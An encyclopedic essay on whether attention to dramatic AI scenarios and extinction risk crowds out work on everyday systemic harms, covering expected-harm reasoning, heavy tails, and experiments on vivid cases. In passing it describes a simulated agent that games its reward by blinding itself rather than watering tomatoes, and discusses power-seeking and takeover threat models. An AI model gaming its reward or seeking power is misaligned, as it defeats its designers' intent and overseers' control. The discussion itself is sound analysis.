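# Dramatic edge cases and systemic harms in AI safety agendas

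## The claim and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in one memorable event or in a pattern that becomes visible only when many cases are counted. With self-driving cars, an example of the first is a car whose brakes fail, so that its software must steer into one of two pedestrians. An example of the second is a fleet that runs for years without facing such a choice, but whose cameras miss, say, one pedestrian in 2,000 from one part of the population and one in 1,000 from another. The brake failure makes a good newspaper story or seminar question, but the fleet may well injure more people. No single crash would reveal the fleet's problem, because any one missed pedestrian looks like bad luck.

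Critics of AI research and policy say that cases like the failed brakes get too much of the available effort, and that people harmed in the other way suffer as a result. They have said this about driverless cars and, far more often since 2023, about warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Whether they are right is largely a factual question, and the answer may differ between newspapers, laboratories and parliaments.

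### Situations and harms

A *dilemma scenario* is a described situation in which a system must choose between a few options that each do serious harm. One example is the car with failed brakes, which descends from the trolley problem, a 1967 thought experiment in which a person can let a runaway trolley run into five workers or divert it towards one. An *edge case* is a rare situation at the limit of what a system's builders prepared it for. It need not be dramatic. A road sign half covered in snow is an edge case, and it usually does no more than slow a car down.

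Three further terms describe how harm spreads. *Aggregate harm* consists of many small or common harms that add up to a large total. If a fleet gives a million rides a week and one ride in 100,000 ends in a minor injury, there are ten injuries a week, or about 520 a year. *Distributional harm* falls more heavily on some groups than on others. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that American judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The software wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. *Structural harm* arises from how institutions, markets or many systems interact, rather than from a single failure. Suppose cheap driverless rides draw passengers off the buses and the city then cuts its bus routes. People who cannot afford the rides are stranded,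 even though every car drove without error. *Systemic harm* is the umbrella term for all three, and is unrelated to "systemic risk", a legal category in the EU's AI Act.

One episode can be both an edge case and a distributional harm, because the first term describes a situation and the second describes who gets hurt. Crawford and Calo retell a 2015 study of a machine-learning system that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it instructed doctors to send home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. Hospital staff routinely sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, so these patients rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, which were the records used to train the system. The episode is a vivid near-disaster, but it is also an error that falls on one group, and tracing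 its cause means studying admission rules. Work on striking cases therefore does not always compete with work on systemic harm, and sometimes the same work does both.

### Crowding out in public concern, research and rules

*Crowding out* means that giving attention or resources to one problem leaves another with less than it would otherwise have had. Critics of AI agendas allege that it happens in three places, but they do not always specify which.

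One scarce resource is public concern, meaning what readers, viewers and voters have in mind. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should worry about an apocalypse, but he fears that if all the alarm is about that, nobody will be able to talk about anything else, such as what AI does to jobs. The claim that talk of AI catastrophe lowers concern for AI's present harms, or action on them, is called the *distraction hypothesis*.

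Crawford and Calo wrote that fears about the future were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". Their concern was research effort, which is limited by grants, working hours and the interest of clever students. A field could neglect systemic harm while the public worried about it a great deal, and the reverse is also possible.

The third version of the claim concerns rules. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that the heads of AI companies market their products as superintelligent instead of discussing faulty and unreliable systems, and lobby for self-regulation so that existing laws will not hold them liable. Gebru calls the result regulatory capture, meaning that an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. This version involves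 a motive, which the other two don't require, since one news story can crowd out another without anyone intending it.

All three versions depend on the same conditions. The budget, whether of money, hours or column inches, must be limited, some of it must shift to the vivid case, and systemic harm must therefore get less than it would have if the vivid case had never come up.

Hardly anyone disputes that budgets are limited in the short run. The philosopher Huw Price, who defends attention to catastrophic risk, concedes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that time and money are finite and that somebody has to choose how to use them. But budgets can grow, because an alarming scenario may attract donors, students and readers who would otherwise have given their money and time to something else. The scenario may also take resources from an unrelated subject rather than from systemic harms, as a front-page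 story about extinction may displace one about football.

The counterfactual loss is the hardest condition to establish. If *s* is the effort that now goes to systemic harm and *s*₀ is the effort that would have gone there without the vivid case, crowding out means that *s* is smaller than *s*₀, and its size is *s*₀ − *s*. Researchers can count *s* with enough patience, but they have to infer *s*₀ from some kind of comparison.

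For this reason, a lopsided agenda alone does not show crowding out. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half studying catastrophe and half studying systemic harm. Five years later it has 200, of whom 140 study catastrophe and 60 study systemic harm. The share working on systemic harm has dropped from 50% to 30%, while the number has risen from 50 to 60. These head counts are consistent with three different effects. If the 90 additional catastrophe researchers would otherwise have become physicists, research on systemic harm has lost nobody. If 30 of them would otherwise have studied bias in lending software, *s*₀ was 90 and the loss is 30 people. Alarm about catastrophe may even have drawn in some people who then turned to lending software, in which case *s*₀ was below 60 and the alarm increased the number studying systemic harm.

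An even split between work on dramatic edge cases and work on systemic harms would not rule out displacement either, since systemic harms might have had three quarters of the field without the competition. A lopsided agenda can also be a mistake even if it displaces nothing, because it puts people on the less important problem. That objection is about priorities, and it needs an argument about how to weigh rare disasters against common harms.

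### Two research communities

Much of the quarrel is between two groups of researchers. *AI safety* centres on dangerous behaviour by AI models and on catastrophe, up to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these concerns to many readers. Much of the field's technical work is *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *AI ethics* centres on harm to people and groups from systems already in use, including bias, inequality, and the environmental cost of computing. Gebru is one of its leading figures. Google dismissed Gebru in 2020 over a paper on the costs of large language models and their tendency to promote racism, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). Gebru then founded the Distributed Artificial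 Intelligence Research Institute. Some institutions work in both fields. Price was academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which set out to study short-term and long-term risks together.

### The argument from 2016 to 2026

Crawford and Calo published their essay in *Nature* in October 2016, after helping to organise a series of White House workshops on AI. They identified three common responses to worries about AI's social effects: companies complied with rules and good practice, designers tried to build users' values into products, and commentators ran thought experiments. They considered each response valuable but insufficient. They criticised two thought experiments, the "robot apocalypse" and the driverless car facing a trolley problem, for framing the issues too narrowly. The trolley problem offers little help with whether to invest in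 autonomous cars or public transport, how safe a car should be before it goes on the road, or how it will affect congestion and employment. They wanted a "social-systems analysis" that would follow a technology's effects on everyone it touches, from conception to regulation.

The essay gives strong examples of neglected harm, but it doesn't count papers or grants, or estimate what researchers would have done if nobody had revived the trolley problem. It makes a good case that a gap existed but leaves open whether thought experiments caused it.

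By 2023 the argument had largely shifted from cars to extinction. In March of that year Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began to warn publicly about AI. In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that this was science fiction presented as science, and that experts had been warning of AI's present risks for years. At the end of the month a large group of professors and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Within days, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raised what was in effect a question about budgets by asking whether extinction by AI was as pressing as the ongoing pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine and climate change.

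In June the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in Price). They also argued, as Crawford and Calo had not, that the image of an all-powerful machine suits technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". From then on, people who made the distraction argument usually also voiced suspicion about who gains from talk of doomsday.

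It became prominent again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post had 37 million views when Marcus (2026) reproduced it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

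Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, accepted that Coxon fairly described what people at the companies believe, but he objected to the effect of such talk. He thought a decade of it had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors take "dangerous" to mean "valuable". He also estimated that people worried about AI doom have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. That figure matters to the research version of the claim only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on systemic harm, and Marcus does not say where it would have gone.

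In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) also accepted that Coxon and Hubinger had spoken in good faith, and listed what he thought legislators should be dealing with: fraud, sexual images of children, copyright and political deepfakes. He cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's point that talk of extinction can serve as a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". He also worried that when reporters say an AI model has "gone rogue", they draw attention to the model and away from the company responsible for leaving its safeguards off. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) made the case from the political left in the same month. In October, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* went further, arguing that the industry had for years set the terms in which everyone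 else discusses AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, took the middle position that a warning can be true and also sell the product.

Critics who allege a deliberate ploy have the weaker case on motive. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page discussion of AI risk from October 2013 that included Dario Amodei, years before he co-founded Anthropic. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. This evidence counts against the idea that companies invented the fear, but it doesn't weaken the smokescreen argument, because a sincere warning takes up as much public attention as a cynical one.

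People who defend attention to catastrophic risks answer that society can and should deal with present harms as well (Brauner and Chan 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). They also appeal to Price's principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious study.

### Kinds of evidence

Most of what both sides have written is argument, and some of it is good, but argument alone cannot establish what *s*₀ was. Philosophers have since criticized the distraction argument premise by premise. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, for example, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that attention is zero-sum.

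Controlled experiments come closest to testing the claim because they randomly assign who reads about catastrophe. Researchers in Zurich have run such experiments on public concern, but the exposure is short and the participants are survey respondents, not funding agencies. News archives and policy records cover years, and sudden bursts of alarm like those of 2023 and 2026 serve as rough natural experiments, although many other things changed in the same months. Surveys about crash dilemmas record what people would like a car to do, which is quite different from the daily work of engineers and regulators.

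Records of deployed systems, such as crash reports, content moderation error rates, and hospital audits and trials, measure the size of the harms that vivid cases supposedly hide. They sometimes also show that a single notorious case led to a general fix. Counts of AI safety papers measure how lopsided the research is, but only by number of papers. Staged tests and incident reports can show whether a dramatic failure in an AI model teaches anything about ordinary failures. Laws, codes and company frameworks show which harms they cover, but seldom why their drafters left others out.

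## When a rare case deserves more attention than a common harm

Risk analysts often compare dangers by their *expected harm*, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a language model that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This method puts rare and common harms on one scale. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person both amount to one expected death.

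Expected harm measures how bad a problem is, but to set priorities, a funder or an engineering manager needs to know how much harm one more unit of effort would avert. If H(e) is the expected harm that remains after e units of effort, the next unit averts H(e) − H(e + 1). This difference is zero for a terrible problem that nobody can do anything about, and for one that earlier work has already solved. Effort should go wherever the next unit averts the most harm, and it should move as that changes.

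### A fleet with three problems

This example uses an imaginary fleet of driverless cars and invented numbers. Twice a year, one of the cars faces a dilemma in which at least one person dies whichever way it steers. The fleet also has a thousand ordinary injury crashes a year, ten of which kill one person each. Finally, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fleet-wide failure that kills 5,000 people, such as a faulty software update that disables every car's brakes at once.

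Suppose a team of engineers has a year to spend on one problem. If they work on dilemmas, they write a better rule for choosing where to steer, which saves one extra life in every ten dilemmas. If they work on ordinary crashes, they improve pedestrian detection and prevent 5% of crashes. If they work on the fleet-wide failure, they release each update to a few cars first, which halves the chance of disaster.

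| Problem | Expected harm per year | Harm averted per year by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | about 2 deaths | 0.2 deaths |
| Ordinary crashes | 10 deaths and 990 non-fatal injury crashes | 0.5 deaths and about 50 non-fatal injury crashes |
| Fleet-wide failure | 5 deaths | 2.5 deaths |

The dilemmas come last in both columns. Ordinary crashes do the most expected harm, but the team prevents more harm by working on the fleet-wide failure if one death counts for more than about 25 non-fatal crashes. A second team should probably work on something else. If further work on updates would cut the remaining risk by only a tenth, it would save 0.25 lives a year, and the second team would do more good by working on pedestrian detection.

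The weak point of the calculation is the one-in-a-thousand chance. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the failure causes 0.05 expected deaths a year, and halving that is worth less than the work on dilemmas. Watching the fleet does little to settle which figure is right, because even at one in a thousand, there is a 99% chance of no failure in ten years. Anyone who argues for the rare case therefore needs evidence beyond the accident record, such as engineering analysis, tests or near misses.

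### Heavy tails

The invented fleet has a single possible disaster. In practice harmful events usually come in a range of sizes, and what matters is how quickly the large ones thin out. A distribution of harm is *heavy-tailed* if a few extreme events make up much of the total. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event does more harm than x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest harm that counts as an event, and a lower α means a heavier tail. As long as α is greater than 1, the worst fraction p of events holds this share of the total harm:

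p^(1 − 1/α)

The smallest event in the worst fraction p has size m·p^(−1/α). Events larger than x cause a share (m/x)^(α − 1) of all harm, and substituting that smallest size for x gives the formula.

When α is 3, the worst 1% of events account for about 5% of the harm, so ignoring them would leave out little of the total. When α is 1.16, the worst 1% account for about 53%, and the worst fifth for about 80%. When α is 1 or below, the average is infinite, the formula no longer applies, and a later event can be far larger than everything recorded before it, however long the record.

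Heavy tails also make short records misleading. With α at 1.16, the worst 0.1% of events cause about 39% of the harm in the long run, yet a log of 500 incidents has a 61% chance of containing none of them. An analyst who adds up the harm in that log will usually conclude that common, moderate events are nearly the whole problem. With α at 3, the same missing events would account for only 1% of the harm.

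Whether a technology has a heavy tail is an empirical question, and the answer can change as the technology spreads. The harm from an ordinary car crash is roughly limited, since one car can hit only so many people. That limit is higher when a whole fleet shares software, because one fault can cause many crashes.

A case is vivid if it comes to mind easily and stays there, but its share of total harm depends on how often it happens and how much damage it does. The dilemmas in the invented fleet are vivid but add little to the total. The faulty update is a dull matter of release procedures but accounts for 29% of expected deaths. Other events, such as a space shuttle exploding on live television, are both vivid and disastrous. Whether a scenario is sensational is therefore not evidence for or against its importance.

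### Reasoning from the striking case

Lawyers have long worried about how a memorable case affects the person who must write a general rule. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that great cases and hard cases make bad law. Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), suspected that ordinary cases do too.

Schauer criticizes the common law, in which judges make rules while settling particular disputes. A rule covers many future cases, so a judge has to picture what those cases will be like, and the one in the courtroom tends to seem typical whether or not it is. Schauer draws on three findings from psychology. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind (*availability*). They start from the first example they meet and adjust too little (*anchoring*). They also give too much weight to the considerations the example raises (*issue framing*).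 Judges' duty to reach a fair result for the people in court makes these errors worse.

One example is *Kumho Tire* (1999), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide what kinds of expert testimony courts should admit. The expert blamed a design defect for the failure of a bald tyre that its owners had repaired badly several times. According to Schauer, the court wrote a rule suited to bogus experts without any serious data on how many experts are bogus.

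The same bias can spoil good rules later. A rule that gives the right result 99% of the time is usually worth keeping, but if only the other 1% comes to court, judges see a string of failures and start changing the rule. Bad rules can also last, because people tend to litigate when both sides think they might win, so disputes that a bad rule settles clearly but wrongly seldom return to court. Schauer proposes deciding early cases narrowly, waiting until many cases have come in, and leaving broad rules to bodies that can study large numbers of cases.

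Emily Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), accepts that the bias exists but thinks the common law partly corrects it. She argues that judges seldom reason from one case alone because they look up precedents and compare the facts of earlier disputes. Sherwin admits she has no data, and Schauer concedes that the examples in his essay may be unrepresentative. They establish a plausible mechanism but don't show how large its effect is.

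Schauer also allows that legislators make the same mistake, for example when they name a statute after a murdered child, and that imagined examples distort judgement too. He suspects that imagined cases distort it less than real ones because nobody has to decide them, but he leaves this idea for others to test. If he is right, his argument applies more strongly to a regulator who writes a rule in the month after a notorious crash than to a philosopher considering a trolley problem.

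Defenders of striking cases value them for other purposes, such as isolating a principle. The trolley problem removes speed, weather, blame and uncertainty, leaving little except the number of deaths and the act of diverting the trolley. This lets people who disagree about the case see what they disagree about, although ethicists dispute how much that helps with the design of cars. AI researchers build toy cases for similar reasons. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simulated agent whose reward depended on having few visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The agent poses no danger to anyone, but it clearly shows how a system can earn its reward without doing what its designer wanted.

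Extreme conditions can also show where a design stops working. The rubber seals, called O-rings, in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets failed in the cold. Engineers at Thiokol, the supplier, had warned of a catastrophe six months before the launch, and they argued for hours against launching on a freezing morning in January 1986. Price recounts that a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, Thiokol's own managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Launches in mild weather could not have shown whether the seals would hold in freezing weather.

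A striking case sometimes exposes a fault that also exists in other systems. The pneumonia model wrongly classified asthma patients as safe to send home, and any hospital model trained on records of past care may have the same problem.

A case does not have to be typical to be useful in these ways. One bucket-wearing agent proves that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it occurs or how bad it will get. Thorstad makes this objection to the tomato case and others like it, which mostly involve very simple systems and fall far short of the misbehaviour that would endanger humanity. A safety team can still learn a great deal from a strange incident, as long as it looks for the cause in ordinary operations before writing a rule around it.

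### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics of catastrophe talk accept that extreme cases can be instructive, but they object to how such talk affects everything else. In 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk suits technology firms, fuels competition between nations, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Swoboda and colleagues collected arguments like these from the press and rebuilt them as a short proof.

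Its opening premise lists four effects of talk about existential risk:

- hype and investment in AI increase;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders aim their bills at AI that does not exist yet.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today. Together, the two premises imply that it does distract, so the argument depends on whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm.

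Investment passes the first test, since funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. It does badly on the second, because the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they have also been prominent in debates about other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down risks. Executives' wealth and existing influence are enough to explain their prominence.

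Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. In 2024, for instance, Google's chief executive called the biased output of its Gemini image generator unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it did not cover smaller, specialised models.

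They also deny that distraction follows from these effects, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum. Concern about a very large risk may lead people to consider the many smaller problems that contribute to it. They concede some trade-offs. For example, a policymaker worried about biased software might put cleaner training data first, while one worried about extinction might think that a waste of effort. They judge the argument as a whole "largely unsupported".

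That verdict is fair as a statement about the burden of proof, since the critics they examine had not shown that catastrophe talk displaced anything. But it doesn't show that nothing was displaced. One governor's signature and veto are a small sample, and even if interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, it might have grown faster without the competition. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is no reason to reject the analysis, but it is relevant to readers who ask what the critics' opponents stand to gain.

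Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument that doesn't depend on any claim about distraction. The argument is that AI can cause a catastrophe only with the help of human recklessness, malice or bad judgement. People have good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, so they need not spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. In the invented fleet, this would mean that careful everyday engineering also prevents the faulty update. But someone may have to study the disaster to learn which kind of carelessness leads to it. If "human failing" covers every decision that contributed to harm, the argument becomes true by definition and no longer guides spending.

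### How low the bar should be

Price answers *Nature* with a different objection, that its editors dismissed a possible catastrophe without the evidence a dismissal requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency department accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each setting, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to prove more. Price argues that a missed warning about AI could kill eight billion people, so those who want to set the warning aside carry the heavier burden of proof.

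The principle follows from expected harm. Suppose that work on a danger costs c and would avert a share s of a harm h, which has probability p. The work pays for itself when p × s × h is greater than c, or in other words when

p > c / (s × h)

The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify working on it. Price's slogan for this is "big bang, low bar". He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Even at those odds, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 800.

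But the slogan leaves out s. If nobody knows how to reduce a danger, its size alone does not justify spending on it, although it may justify a cheap attempt to find out how. The inequality also compares doing the work with doing nothing, whereas a funder has to compare it with the best alternative. Price's reply is therefore a good answer to an editorial that told people to stop talking about doomsday, but it gives much less guidance on whether work on catastrophe should get a tenth of the research budget or half of it. Price asks only for a research community that studies near and distant risks together.

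A well-known objection to this kind of reasoning is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster can make up for any probability, however tiny, whoever invents the biggest disaster can demand all the money. Price accepts the objection in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because experts' probability estimates are far from tiny. Those estimates are rough, but so were those for *Challenger*, where NASA's management aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 and its engineers estimated about one in 100.

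Thorstad instead disputes the probability of catastrophe. One of the two main arguments for expecting AI catastrophe starts from the fact that power helps with almost any goal and concludes that advanced AI systems will seek it at humanity's expense. Thorstad thinks the premise falls far short of supporting the conclusion. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument must show that AI systems would care so little about anything else that they would pursue power until people had permanently lost control. Thorstad argues that neither the informal versions nor the best-known mathematical version shows this.

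Part of the case rests on weak evidence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model's answers in conversation are a poor guide to what it will do during a long task. The logical gap still remains, and Thorstad is right to conclude that doubts about the probability of AI catastrophe make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. Those doubts do not reduce the probability to zero, however, and with so much at stake, the probability needed to justify attention remains low.

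*Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the think tank Brookings, recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks, because resources are limited, but insists that policymakers must understand the existential threat. This is consistent with the arithmetic if early work on the large danger takes few resources and is informative, and later work is less so on both counts, as with the second team in the invented fleet. Whether AI safety research has reached that stage is a matter of judgement.

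### When structural harm is the catastrophe

Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate catastrophe from systemic harm, as the argument so far has done. Her paper distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system that pursues the wrong goal. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change follows the second pattern, since its harm comes from many emissions that each matter little.

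Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, household devices are open to attack, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of this is fatal by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe anything they read start to riot, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. AI ethics researchers already study every element of this story.

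If social harms can compound into an existential catastrophe, research on surveillance or misinformation is also research on existential risk. Kasirzadeh wants work on superintelligence to continue, with equal attention to how social harms compound. The decisive risk from superintelligence calls for central control over the most advanced systems, while the accumulative risk from social harms calls for a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share data.

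The story is an illustration, and she attaches no probability to it. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic showed how fast a shock can travel and is no evidence that its effects would be permanent. Permanence distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a severe but temporary one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets the same demanding standard for the case in which people survive but lose control. They must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it.

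*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain how people could permanently lose that influence without a takeover, a crash or any plot by machines. It begins with why economies and states serve human interests at all. People exert some control explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The rest is implicit, because these institutions need people to function. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms supply what people want because people have money to spend, and most of that money comes from work that firms need.

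AI that does the work better and more cheaply would gradually undo this arrangement. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions fall behind competitors that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their labour. These losses reinforce each other, because companies that grow rich from automation can use that wealth to influence the laws and culture that might have restrained them. People might remain rich for a long time while losing influence over events. In the worse scenario, AI operations outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford basic necessities.

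Cruel regimes of the past needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, and that dependence limited what they could do. AI could remove this limit. The harm is structural because it could occur even if every firm and ministry acts sensibly and every AI model does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual systems is not enough.

The most direct criticism comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the feedback that would slow the process. People organise, resist and change their minds, often because someone has warned them. Expectations alone can produce large effects, as when a rumour of insolvency causes a run on a sound bank. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but argue that pressure from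 one institution would weaken resistance in the others. This gives reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but not to expect it to fail everywhere and permanently. Jedlička's point also complicates the distraction argument, because alarm about a distant catastrophe may help make it less likely.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to judge by the test of harm averted. The possible harm is enormous, but Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it, so we don't know how much harm further work would avert. They suggest starting with ways to estimate how much influence people have already lost. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does part of this by studying patterns of disempowerment in everyday use of language models. It argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the assistants shift what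 those teams value, and the teams still outcompete people who work alone, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still doing it.

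## Experiments on vivid cases and public concern

Psychologists have studied since the 1970s why some dangers hold people's attention and others don't. Their work helps explain how a vivid case can attract more concern than its share of the harm justifies. The distraction hypothesis also requires that people become less concerned about other problems as a result, which two political scientists in Zurich tested directly in 2024.

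### Why some harms are easier to notice

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described the mental shortcut that Schauer blames for some judicial errors. Someone estimating the local divorce rate, for instance, may go by how easily divorced acquaintances come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when an example is easy to recall for some other reason.

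In one of their ten studies, they asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that start with a given letter, such as "kitchen" for K, come to mind more readily than words that have it third, such as "ask". Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that each letter came first twice as often as third. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

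People make similar mistakes about danger. *Availability*, an essay on the same bias from the site Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that murder was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as murder. One likely reason is that people talk more about murders than suicides. People overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated steady ones, which resembles what critics say about AI. But the study doesn't show that people would have thought more about heart disease if they had talked less about murder.

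Paul Slovic, who worked on the 1978 study, found that people also respond to the character of a risk. The standard reference is his 1987 *Science* article, *Perception of risk*. Course notes from Sacramento State's *Honors 101* list the traits it covers. A risk scores high on *dread* if it is involuntary, fatal, catastrophic, unfairly distributed, hard to reduce, growing, and dangerous to future generations. It scores high on a second scale, the *unknown*, if it is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect, and poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed to it. The notes give nuclear power as an example of a dreaded risk and genetically engineered food as an example of an unknown one.

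Extinction caused by AI has nearly every trait on both lists, but a biased lending system also has several. Applicants don't choose to have the software assess them, they can't see how it works, and it treats some groups unfairly. Dread therefore helps catastrophe attract more concern, but the advantage isn't overwhelming.

### Rokia and the statistics

The *identifiable victim effect* is the tendency to give more to a particular person in need than to people described only by numbers. In 1987, for example, the American public sent over $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas.

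In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested the effect with real money. Their experimenter approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania and paid each $5 to fill in an unrelated survey. Each person then got a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. On average, people gave $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

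Half the participants first read a short lesson about the effect, which used Baby Jessica as its example. Among them, the average gift was $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims. The lesson narrowed the gap, almost entirely by reducing what people gave to Rokia.

Two other studies in the same paper had similar results. In one, with 159 people, adding the figures to Rokia's letter cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In the other, people gave less to Rokia if they had just done some arithmetic than if they had just written down how words such as "baby" made them feel. Neither exercise changed what people gave to the statistical victims.

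These results count against the expectation that concern withdrawn from a vivid case will go to the many people it overshadows, because the participants kept the money. Small and colleagues suggested that although identifiable victims distort where aid goes, charities might raise less in total without them. Their participants never had to choose between Rokia and the millions, but the paper cites an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which some people could give to a single named victim, a group of named victims, or both. Those people gave similar amounts to the single victim and the group, and they gave less on average than people who could help only one or the other.

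FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the original study, by Maier and co-authors, and records it as a failure. In the first Pennsylvania study, the type of victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts. Maier and co-authors estimated it at zero, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

Maier and co-authors also reanalysed a 2016 review of 41 results from 22 experiments, which had found a weak average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Once they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002. Other researchers then repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's early experiments with 1,835 Americans and found no effect.

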